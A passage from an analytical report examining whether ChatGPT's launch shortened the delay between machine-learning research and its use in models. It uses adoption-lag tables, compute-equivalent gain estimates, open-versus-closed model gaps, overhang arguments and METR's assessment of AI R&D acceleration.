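| Papers written jointly by universities and companies | Rare | Rare | No |

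The quick changes were in company registrations and papers, which need only a few people and little money. Spending on data centres took a year or two longer to rise. The extra papers and computing power both add to the ideas firms could use, so the stock of unused ideas would have grown in the years after ChatGPT unless firms also began to take up ideas much faster.

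## Did machine-learning techniques reach products sooner after ChatGPT?

Counts of new firms and papers rose soon after ChatGPT's launch, but they don't show when a company first used a particular idea. Developers of some AI models publish technical reports listing the techniques they used, which makes it possible to date first use in those models. Among eight well-known techniques, the ones published after ChatGPT's launch took much less time to reach a major model than the ones published before it. A good part of the difference probably comes from how people choose such examples and from how few large models existed before late 2021.

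### Eight techniques

Four of the techniques date from before ChatGPT's launch. *Sparse mixture of experts* splits part of a network into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each word, so the model can store more without doing more arithmetic. *Learning from human preferences* uses people's rankings of answers to guide training, as was done for ChatGPT. *Multi-query attention* makes a transformer's parallel attention units, called heads, share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. *Rotary position encoding* marks a word's position in the text by rotating its query and key vectors by a corresponding angle.

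The other four came later. *Grouped-query attention* is a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model on people's choices between answers, without a second model to predict those choices. *Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict the next several words at once. *Muon* is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training, that keeps a few directions from dominating each adjustment.

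The table lists each technique's first use within a fixed set of models, to avoid searching harder for early uses of some techniques than of others. Up to mid-2023, the set includes the ten largest well-documented language models that Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, used to study which techniques companies adopt. From 2023, it also includes the main open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a timeline by Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*. OpenAI's documented products are also in the set. The waits are in calendar months and were calculated for this report.

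| Technique | Published | First use in the set | Wait | Inventor → user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | PanGu-Σ, March 2023 | 74 months | Google → Huawei |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 months | OpenAI and DeepMind → OpenAI |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | AlphaCode, February 2022 | 27 months | Google → DeepMind (same owner) |
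| Rotary position encoding | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 months | Zhuiyi → Google |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months | Google → Meta |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 7 months | Stanford → Mistral |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months | Meta → DeepSeek |
| Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months | Independent researchers → Moonshot |

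All four later techniques reached a model in the set within 24 months, compared with only one of the four earlier ones. The average wait fell from about three and a half years to six months. With so few cases, chance could explain part of the difference. If publication date made no difference, all four later techniques would be among the five that took 24 months or less about one time in 14.

The dates in the table are approximate. Muon's inventors shared code two months before their write-up, and the paper on rotary encoding appeared two months after the date in the table. Some techniques have no clear starting date. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a common way of keeping a network's weights small, because it goes back to statistical methods from the 1940s.

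The set of models also leaves out some early uses. The volunteer group EleutherAI used rotary encoding in its GPT-J model in June 2021, and Meta released a translation model with a mixture of experts in July 2022. Including them would not move either technique across the 24-month line. Several of the earlier models, including PaLM and AlphaCode, were not open to the public at first, so the table partly measures use inside companies rather than in products.

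### What the choice of examples does

Right-censoring is a bigger problem here because the list contains only successes. Someone choosing examples in 2026 can include a technique from 2017 that took six years to catch on, but not one from 2024 that will take as long.

A longer list shows how strong the effect can be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) dates 36 techniques used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of them, 12 of which came from outside DeepSeek. By Barnett's dates, when DeepSeek-V3 came out, the nine outside techniques published before ChatGPT were 68 months old on average, and the three published after ChatGPT were 12 months old.

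The apparent speed-up, nearly sixfold, comes mostly from splitting the techniques by publication date. DeepSeek-V3 came out 25 months after ChatGPT, so any technique published between the two releases was at most 25 months old when DeepSeek-V3 came out. Splitting any model's techniques at a date two years before its release would produce a similar gap, even if nothing had happened on that date.

Counting uses within 24 months, as in the table of eight, removes this problem for techniques that are at least two years old, but it does not remove the bias towards successes. A table of later techniques would be unlikely to include DenseFormer, a 2024 method that lets each layer of a network use a weighted average of all the earlier layers' outputs. Few people would think of it, because it hasn't become famous.

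The choice of earlier techniques matters just as much. Cottier and colleagues' list also includes sparse attention, in which each word looks at only some of the others. OpenAI published it in April 2019 and used a version in GPT-3 about 14 months later. DeepMind released its 2022 rule for balancing a model's size against its training data together with Chinchilla, a model that followed the rule, so there was no delay. Adding these two techniques changes the share of earlier techniques that were put to use quickly from one of four to three of six.

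Both of those quick cases stayed inside one company, which usually shortens the wait. The five techniques that DeepSeek invented itself were about six months old on average when DeepSeek-V3 came out, though Barnett warns that developers are also more likely to cite their own work. The later half of the table is more impressive because all four techniques moved from one organisation to another and still took eight months or less. OpenAI took 55 months to bring its own invention, learning from human preferences, to a product.

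### Smaller changes and more models

The later techniques were perhaps easier to adopt. Grouped-query attention modifies multi-query attention, which was already in use, and direct preference optimization simplifies a kind of training that ChatGPT had made standard. An engineer could adopt either one by replacing one part of a working system. In 2017, by contrast, no chatbot was good enough to be worth training on human preferences.

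We can check this against two small changes from before the launch. RMSNorm, from October 2019, is a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a steady size. SwiGLU, from February 2020, changes the formula a network applies between layers of multiplication. Among the same models, RMSNorm first appears in DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and SwiGLU in PaLM in April 2022, each after 26 months. Easy changes therefore also seem to have taken longer to be adopted before ChatGPT.

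However, Google put a close variant of SwiGLU, from the same paper, into a smaller public model called mT5 by October 2020. That took only eight months, about as long as the later techniques took. The apparent 26-month wait arose partly because few companies were building very large language models in 2020. Cottier and colleagues' ten models all date from October 2021 or later, and apart from OpenAI's products the set contains nothing earlier.

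Eight of those ten models came out between October 2021 and May 2022, so the number of large models that could use a new technique rose sharply about a year before ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT did not start that rise, but it may have kept the number high by bringing in money and new companies.

Secrecy makes the later waits harder to judge. Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because the companies had disclosed too little about them. If GPT-4 used a mixture of experts, for example, the technique's first use in a major model could be slightly earlier than the date in the table. Hidden uses, which have probably become more common since 2022, make waits look longer than they are. Companies that hold back papers until a product is ready make waits look shorter.

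### Published ideas that do not work

A fairer test would track all the ideas published in a given year, whether or not they became famous. Most of them would never reach a product, for good reasons.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why companies had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer. They rebuilt dozens of variants in the same software, trained them on the same data, and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. Most variants did not help much. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct.

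Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with mostly newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They compared 19 modifications with a standard model on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also trained the standard model three times from different random starts to measure how much scores vary by chance. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, they found that two modifications were clearly better than the standard model and five were clearly worse.

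One of the two winners, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters, where training broke down in all three attempts. Only Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, passed at both sizes. The team did not tune the settings for each method, so some of the methods that failed might do better if tuned.

Unused ideas count as slack only if they would have helped. If only one or two in 19 published changes are worth using, industry could adopt the useful ones quickly and still use a low share of the total. A better comparison would follow only the ideas that pass an independent test.

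A small version of this is possible for the earlier period, using Narang and colleagues' results. The winning techniques in their February 2021 results included RMSNorm, SwiGLU, mixture of experts, and product key memory, which gives a network a large lookup table of stored information. According to Barnett's list, Llama 3 used the first two in 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 used mixture of experts, but neither used product key memory. The later period has almost no techniques to follow yet. Softpick, for example, was published in 2025, so its first 24 months end in 2027.

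### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The response to OpenAI's o1 is a more direct case of companies reacting to a rival. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. The company published graphs of the results, which showed rivals that the approach worked. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the full intermediate steps from users.

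On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights and a description of its training. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models at its release, which matches the time between the releases of o1 and R1.

The underlying ideas were already in print before those 130 days began, so the figure doesn't measure how long they took to reach a product. In January 2022, researchers at Google had published a paper on getting models to reason in steps, and reinforcement learning is decades older. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek described using reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. It showed a preview of R1 in November, 69 days after o1's release, which would have been very difficult for a company starting from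 nothing. So o1 probably sped up or enlarged a project that DeepSeek already had. Google also already had a prototype when it responded to ChatGPT.

Other companies released reasoning models soon after o1. Alibaba did so in November 2024, Google in December, and Anthropic in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI lists as a reasoning model. We would expect similar products within six months if there was a demonstration effect, but also if several companies had been working on the same idea at the same time and none had needed o1's example.

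Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek all released reasoning models, or previews of them, before DeepSeek published its recipe in a paper. Leading companies therefore seem to have needed, at most, proof that the approach worked. Smaller groups probably depended much more on DeepSeek's recipe and weights.

The o1 case doesn't isolate the effect of commercial success either. Unlike ChatGPT, which brought little new science, o1 was a clear technical advance, so rivals could have been reacting to its scores in mathematics and programming as much as to expected sales.

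### The gap between open and closed models

If companies had kept getting faster at copying one another, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models might have shrunk. Raschka measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
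|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The figures do not fall steadily. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when it was released, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

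Other measurements also show no steady fall in the gap. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in an earlier analysis and four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. It may be larger on private tests because some developers of open-weight models had prepared for the public questions.

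Even for a single model, the measured lag depends heavily on the tests. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 begin on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, in May 2024, so on his index Meta had caught up with GPT-4o by July. The research firm SemiAnalysis used different tests and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months rather than a little over two.

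These gaps in test scores suggest that a method a leading company keeps secret rarely gives it more than about a year's advantage in public models, but they do not measure the lag between research and use. A company can match a rival's score by using a different technique, using more chips, or training on the output of the rival's model. Closed companies may also reach a score with private models months before they release anything. A steady gap does not rule out faster use of research, because the gap would stay the same if both groups had sped up equally.

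### Did more computing power shorten the wait?

Some techniques may have been adopted late because they needed bigger computers, rather than because companies lacked interest. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. When Google published it in 2019, most tests used small models that had plenty of memory, so the technique brought little benefit. It became valuable as models grew. For much of its 27-month wait, therefore, most models would have gained little from it.

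Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar pattern for the transformer itself. Its advantage over an older kind of recurrent network grew with training compute. But when they reversed several later changes in an up-to-date transformer, including RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding, the loss in efficiency was about the same at every size they tested.

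Techniques that help equally at every model size can be used to test this explanation, because a shortage of compute shouldn't delay them. RMSNorm and SwiGLU still took 26 months to reach the large models in the set, so something else must have delayed them, such as the lack of large models to use them in. In the later period, more chips also can't easily explain why Mistral used direct preference optimization after seven months, because the technique makes training simpler and cheaper.

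Compute also matters for inventing a technique, but Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could still have developed about half of the 36 techniques he examined. The bottleneck was probably getting to try a technique in a very large training run, where a mistake can waste months of work and many millions of dollars.

### Shared code

Working code makes a technique easier to try, and there is now a great deal of it. Schneider and Abraham (2025), in *AI Exchange Platforms*, counted about 400,000 AI models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and about 70,000 entries on Papers with Code, which linked research papers to software. These counts do not show whether the sites led companies to use new research sooner.

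Narang and colleagues found some indirect evidence that small details of how a technique is programmed, which papers often leave out, can decide whether it helps. Several of the techniques that worked in their tests came from people who had used the same software as Narang's team. A company that can run the inventor's own code avoids much of the risk of getting those details wrong.

Muon is probably the best example. Its inventors developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so anyone could run the code and check the gain in minutes. The shared code helped Moonshot start early, but the company still needed months of work to adapt Muon. It first adjusted the size of Muon's updates so that the method would work in larger models. For Kimi K2, it added a step to stop some attention scores from growing out of control.

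The effect of shared code is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, because companies released more open-weight models after the launch. Hugging Face and Papers with Code both existed years earlier, which suggests that some of the drop in the delay between research and products would have happened anyway. As with TensorFlow, it would help to compare techniques released with and without ready-made code, before and after the launch.

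### AI that writes the code

AI coding tools could also shorten the wait by turning a paper into a working program without an engineer, but they mostly came too late for the techniques in the table. *ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 language models on writing the code for new ideas from 2024 and 2025 papers, and the best model got less than 40 percent of the code right. Meta adopted grouped-query attention in 2023, when coding models were much weaker than these, and Mistral and DeepSeek had adopted the next two techniques by the end of 2024, so engineers must have done most of that work themselves.

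Coding models have improved a lot since those tests, so they could matter much more for techniques published from 2025 onwards. Even so, each wait may shorten only modestly. Suppose a technique takes 7 months to reach a model: one month to write the code, two to test it, and four until the company's next big training run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the wait falls only to 6.1 months.

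Making code easier to write could have a larger effect on how many ideas a company tries. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training one model of 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips. One such machine could test all 19 modifications in less than two weeks, once somebody had written the code. If one in 19 ideas works, a laboratory that tests 190 a year instead of 19 would find ten that work instead of one.

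However, quick tests can mislead. In those experiments, a model modified to use sigmoid attention had an error only 2.4 percent higher than the standard model's on the usual measure of training progress, but it scored 16 percentage points lower on the 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A laboratory that lets AI try hundreds of ideas will still need slower, more expensive tests to find out which ones belong in a product.

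## How much unused knowledge was there before ChatGPT, and has it run out?

Companies may have adopted published techniques faster after ChatGPT, but this would have made little difference if few good unused techniques were left. Researchers can estimate in hindsight how much those techniques would have improved training. They compare an older training method with a version that adds techniques already published at the time but adopted by companies only later. If the older method needs three times as much training compute to reach the same result, the techniques have a *compute-equivalent gain* of three.

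Because training compute grows every year, a gain also corresponds to a length of time. If the gain is G and compute grows by a factor of k a year, companies could get the same improvement by keeping their old methods and waiting for more compute, which would take

ln G / ln k

years. With G = 3 and k = 4, that is 0.8 years. With k = 5, which is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models, it is 0.7 years. This measures slack in years of progress, or how far ahead companies would have been if they had used all the techniques at once.

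### Undoing four changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one change at a time. SwiGLU gave a gain of 1.17, and rotary encoding gave a gain of 1.44 over the original way of marking a word's position. Placing normalization, which keeps the numbers in a network at a steady size, before each layer instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments made during training changed the result by less than 5 percent.

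Multiplying the separate gains for a transformer with all four kinds of change gives 3.55, but when the team undid all four at once, it measured a gain of only 1.33. Multiplying exaggerates the slack because removing one technique from a modern network can do more damage than the technique's absence did in an older network. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

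The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7 for the same four changes, all of which had been published by 2021. If compute grows fourfold a year, the unused knowledge equals two and a half months of compute growth by the first figure and almost nine months by the second.

### What GPT-3 could have gained

GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text OpenAI trained it on. DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing the two, published eight months before ChatGPT's launch, lets us estimate how much this cost. Gundlach and colleagues give its formula for a model's prediction error:

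error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. No model can get its error below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so most of the avoidable error came from having too little text.

By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have done about as well. Training it would take about 1.1 × 10²³ operations instead of 3.1 × 10²³. This roughly threefold saving is equivalent to 0.8 years of growth in compute, if compute grows fourfold a year. The smaller model would also cost much less to run. But OpenAI would have needed four times as much text, and the formula estimates only how well a model predicts the next token, which is an imperfect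 measure of how useful a chatbot is.

### Other small-scale tests

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab added layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. The three changes together produced about a 3.5-fold gain. That figure overestimates the unused knowledge in 2022, because layer normalization had been in common use for years. FlashAttention also saves time and memory without reducing the number of operations.

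*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers a longer period. Patel and Han retrained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better models gave a gain of 3.7 and better data a gain of 12. The text collections improved mostly because their makers got better at selecting good pages from the web. The newest model and the newest data together gave a gain of about 15, well below the 44 you would get by multiplying the two separate gains.

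A gain measured over the whole period is a rough ceiling on slack, because it includes both techniques that were published but unused in 2022 and everything researchers invented afterwards. So if better model designs yielded less than a fourfold saving in six years, the design ideas available in 2022 cannot have been worth much more than that at this scale. The ceiling leaves out useful ideas that companies still haven't adopted, but independent tests suggest that few published changes to the transformer fall into that group.

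In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion from published results. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than a factor of ten. He checked this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019.

That is a saving of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account is plausible, and did not measure each one separately. If the true breakdown is similar, rather little of the saving came from neglected research ideas.

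The record log of the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which Muon appeared, gives more detail. It starts in May 2024 with a version of GPT-2 that took 45 minutes to reach a fixed error on eight H100 chips. By mid-October the record was 12 minutes.

| Change | Record afterwards | Mostly old ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding and a better learning rate | 31.4 minutes | Yes |
| Muon, then improvements to it | 22.3 minutes | No |
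| Four small changes, including two published in 2020 and 2021 | 15.2 minutes | Yes |
| A cheaper way of running Muon | 13.1 minutes | No |
| A newer version of the PyTorch library | 12.0 minutes | No |

The two steps that used mostly old ideas made training about 2.1 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 3.75 times. The old ideas alone probably contributed less than that, because those steps also included ordinary tuning and a trick for using the chips more efficiently. The contest shows that a few people could quickly find useful techniques in old papers. But it measures time on fixed hardware with a tiny model, and large companies were already using some of these techniques.

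| Estimate | Gain | Worth, if compute grows 4× a year | Worth, if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four transformer changes, fitted curves (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.33 | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| The same changes, individual runs | 2.7 | 8.6 months | 7.4 months |
| Steps in the NanoGPT contest that used mostly old ideas | 2.1 | 6.4 months | 5.5 months |
| A better balance of size and text for GPT-3 | 3 | 9.5 months | 8.2 months |
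| Better model designs, 2019–25 (Patel and Han) | 3.7 | 11.3 months | 9.8 months |
| Better learning methods since 2018 (Byrnes) | Under 10 | Under 20 months | Under 17 months |

The amount of unused knowledge in November 2022 also depends on whose models we consider. A company still training models the way OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 could have gained a factor of three from a better balance, 1.33 to 2.7 from the four transformer changes, and up to two from a mixture of experts, according to the earlier studies that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 8 to 16, worth 18 to 24 months. The actual total would be lower, because the gains overlap and GPT-3 already had a modern learning-rate schedule.

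But industry had already used most of these ideas. By April 2022 DeepMind had used the balancing rule, and Google's PaLM had used SwiGLU and rotary encoding. Of the techniques in this calculation, only mixture of experts had yet to appear in one of the large language models examined earlier. A twofold gain is worth six months. So the stock of ideas that no company used was probably small, though an individual company could still have gained a good deal by copying its competitors.

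Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out learning from human preferences, one of the ideas that mattered most for ChatGPT. This technique made a model much more useful in conversation, but it did not make the original training more efficient. An unused idea of this kind could be very valuable to customers without adding anything to this measure.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

The main objection to these estimates is that they come from small models. Some techniques help much more when the model is large, so a small test would miss most of their value. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017.

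The avoidable part of the error fell with compute to the power of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At those rates, halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times more compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times more for the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with scale. In the team's tests, it was 7.9 times at one error level and 29 times at a lower one. The team estimates that it was about 77 times at the amounts of compute common in 2017.

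The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

- about 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer
- 3.7 from balancing model size and text properly
- about 2.6 from everything else they counted, including mixture of experts

In logarithms, which is the natural way to divide up gains that multiply, the first two account for 88 percent. Both grow with scale.

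The 3,360 figure is very uncertain because the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the compute used for the biggest model tested, so a small error in a curve's slope changes the total enormously. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful way of making the same change gave a range from 17 to over 2 million. The finding that the transformer and the better balance account for most of the gain was much more robust than the total.

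An earlier estimate had put the total gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that progress came from using the same idea with more compute, rather than from constantly finding valuable new ones. In their example, each model in a series of modern transformers with a mixture of experts is trained with more compute than the last. The series seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that a few ideas of this kind, together with better data, may explain most of the measured progress.

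Most of the 352-fold gain was therefore not slack in 2017, because nobody had yet trained a model large enough to get the full benefit of the published idea. It was not slack in 2022 either, because by then every leading company used transformers. A company that trained a larger transformer in 2023 got more out of an idea it was already using.

### Was the shortage one of money or attention?

If an idea helps only at large scale, engineers who don't use it in small models are waiting for someone to pay for more compute, rather than overlooking the idea. Multi-query attention, which did not improve training efficiency in Josephson's small model, is a fairly clear example.

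The rule for balancing model size and training text is a less clear case. Byrnes gives two reasons why researchers took until 2022 to correct the earlier rule: the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and finding it required a long series of expensive training runs. Both reasons point to a shortage of compute, but the delay was in discovering the corrected rule. Once DeepMind had found it, anyone planning a large model could use it immediately and save money.

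Money and attention are also harder to separate than the objection implies. In 2022 the large cloud companies were already spending far more on equipment than any single training run cost, so they could have paid for larger models if they had expected enough customers. They lacked a reason to spend the money on this particular technology, and a commercial shock can provide one. In that case, the old ideas would count as slack only after the shock.

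Researchers may not need a full-size model to recognize a good idea, either. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, argues that they can test it on models of several small sizes and extend the trend to larger ones. Josephson accepts part of this but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which most outsiders cannot afford. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea could make small models worse but large ones better. Researchers who tested such an idea only on small models, and kept only what helped, would reject it.

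Some companies seem to have left a lot of known research unused even after ChatGPT. According to Josephson, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours, on better chips, for the largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier. That is an 11-fold difference between two leading open-weight models. If unused knowledge explained the whole difference, it would be equivalent to about 1.7 years of compute growth.

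Much of what DeepSeek used was not older knowledge that Meta had neglected. DeepSeek had invented some of the techniques, and others were too recent for Meta to use. But mixture of experts had been in print since 2017, and Meta had the money, chips and staff to use it. Meta may have chosen a simpler design because a failed training run would have cost so much. In that case, caution about risk explains the choice better than a shortage of money or attention does.

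### The argument over overhangs

AI forecasters have argued for years about whether unused capacity could cause a sudden jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected fairly continuous progress. He argued that if many people are trying to profit from a technology, they will already have made most of the easy improvements, so there should be no large store left to find. Byrnes describes this as the view that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. On the opposing view, researchers need thousands of person-years to find a long list of improvements, which together make an enormous difference.

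Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view, because improvements beyond the transformer have been modest. But he expects a new kind of AI to replace language models at some point, and its abilities could rise very suddenly if researchers quickly reach the limit of what it can do.

The small gains fit Christiano's argument reasonably well, but his condition did not hold for the whole period. Few companies were trying to earn money from very large language models in 2019, so there should have been more slack then than after many companies began competing. The faster use of new techniques after ChatGPT is consistent with this, although DeepSeek's large saving in 2024 shows that some slack remained despite the competition.

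In Davidson's own forecasting model, from 2023, companies rapidly raise their spending on AI once its abilities impress investors. This could happen even if no good idea had gone unused, so he and Christiano could both be right about the same launch. So far, Davidson's prediction fits capital spending better than training compute. Capital spending rose above its old trend by 2025, but growth in training compute did not visibly change when ChatGPT came out.

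AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, made the broadest historical search for overhangs in other technologies. An overhang could occur in AI if a government banned progress for several years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, companies might use the better chips to catch up in one jump. The group's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds almost no examples.

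The closest case was the land speed record. It did not change from 1939 to 1947 and did not rise much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. Perhaps nobody built such a car sooner because few people had much money to spend on one.

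This evidence is more useful for understanding pauses than launches. A ban drives away investors and staff, which AI Impacts suggests is one reason technologies don't catch up afterwards, whereas a successful launch attracts both. The study also looked for jumps visible over decades, so releasing six or nine months' worth of slack would hardly show on most of its graphs.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained in 2018. The weaker it would have been, the more companies lacked knowledge gained between 2018 and 2023, rather than just compute. It would probably have been moderately weaker, because companies also learn from each large training run how to manage the next one.

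### Has the jump faded?

Using up slack should speed up progress for a few years, after which the effect fades. For AI, the expected jump is small. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by three each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If companies also use up slack worth another factor of three over two years, effective compute grows about 21-fold a year during those years. On a log scale, progress is 22 percent faster for two years and then returns to its old rate.

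Current data are too rough to reveal a two-year rise of 22 percent, or to show whether it had ended. Patel and Han cite the common estimate that better methods and data add a factor of three a year, but its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

The abilities of the best models did not jump early on either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. The next model without built-in reasoning to set a record was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, with 126.5, a difference well within the margin of error. By September 2024 the record had risen to 132.7. GPT-4 can't be a result of ChatGPT's launch, because OpenAI had finished training it before then. Rivals spent most of the next year catching up with GPT-4, and they could have used many published ideas to do so without raising the record.

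Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress later sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models such as o1 improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. It finds no acceleration on the fourth. The speedup could be a delayed effect of using knowledge that was unused before ChatGPT, since hiring and building take time, but reasoning models are a more direct explanation.

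Reinforcement learning, the decades-old technique behind those models, could not work well until language models were good enough to succeed at some tasks without it, as Millidge (2025) points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. In a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds once in a million tries will almost certainly produce no successes for the training to reward, while one that succeeds once in 20 will produce about 50. The missing input was a better starting model, so reinforcement learning is a weaker example of a neglected idea than it first appears. Millidge also describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of scaling up, and says the large companies accepted bigger changes to model design only later.

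The speed-up from reinforcement learning may have its own limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI can do about half of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about these measurements, estimates that the length of these tasks has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

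Suppose a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, and the share it spends on reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 percent in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth must fall back towards fourfold a year. The company would have used up most of the compute it could move from other uses, even if it never ran short of ideas.

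### The speed-up at Anthropic

At Anthropic, at least, progress had not slowed by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of a leading company's progress, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, examined unpublished data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

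The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. METR had other evidence that it considered more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

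METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with research. If the pace has doubled, progress without that help would still be about 1.2 times the old pace. On these numbers, if the release of old ideas was fading, that had not pulled progress below its earlier rate. But the earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, when any release could already have been under way, so the comparison is a weak test of whether it has faded.

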